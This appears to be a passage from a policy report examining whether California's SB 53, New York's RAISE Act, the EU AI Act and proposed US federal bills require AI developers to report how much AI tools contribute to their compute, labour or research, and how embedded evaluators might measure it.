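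As of December 2026, California, New York and the European Union do not require developers to report AI's share of their compute, labour or research tasks, or any figure for acceleration.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They can decide whether to include a share figure in those summaries.

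SB 53 does have useful rules about honesty. It bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban probably would not cover "not yet by a factor of 2", which matched the company's central estimate. To protect trade secrets or security, developers can redact the documents they publish under the law, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can. They must also keep the full versions for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two.

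Each company writes its own framework, so the duty to follow it is only as strict as the text. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic created a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate from its main safety policy, weaker than it, and has no binding provisions on internal use.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closely modelled on California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where SB 53 usually allows 15 days, and sets up an oversight office within New York's financial regulator. That office could eventually ask for more consistent figures, but the Act itself includes no measure of the share of compute or labour that AI tools contribute.

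The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring these figures. Developers of general-purpose models must document the compute used in training and give the figure to the AI Office on request. That total can include compute used to generate synthetic data, which is one way AI tools contribute, but developers don't have to report that part separately. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can request further information to check compliance, so it could probably obtain a breakdown, one company at a time.

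Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three US federal proposals, none of which is law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

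None of the three seems to require a share figure. But a limit on capability growth would need an agreed measure of the pace of progress, and officials enforcing it would face the same disputes about baselines as METR did. The government evaluators could help more directly, because they could check job logs without being invited.

OpenAI wants the law to require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Such a law could produce regular figures on automation, but OpenAI hasn't specified which ones. Anthropic has suggested that other developers regularly publish measurements like its own, according to Business Today.

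In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory risk assessments and outside evaluators inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman supports giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. However, Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill Anthropic shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law. He thought the bill had some good provisions but was not clearly better than no bill.

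Embedded evaluators would largely solve the problem of access. This would give them an advantage over METR, which is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews but depends on companies to grant it access. Embedded evaluators would still need a common allocation rule, because without one, evaluators at two companies with identical records could report very different shares.
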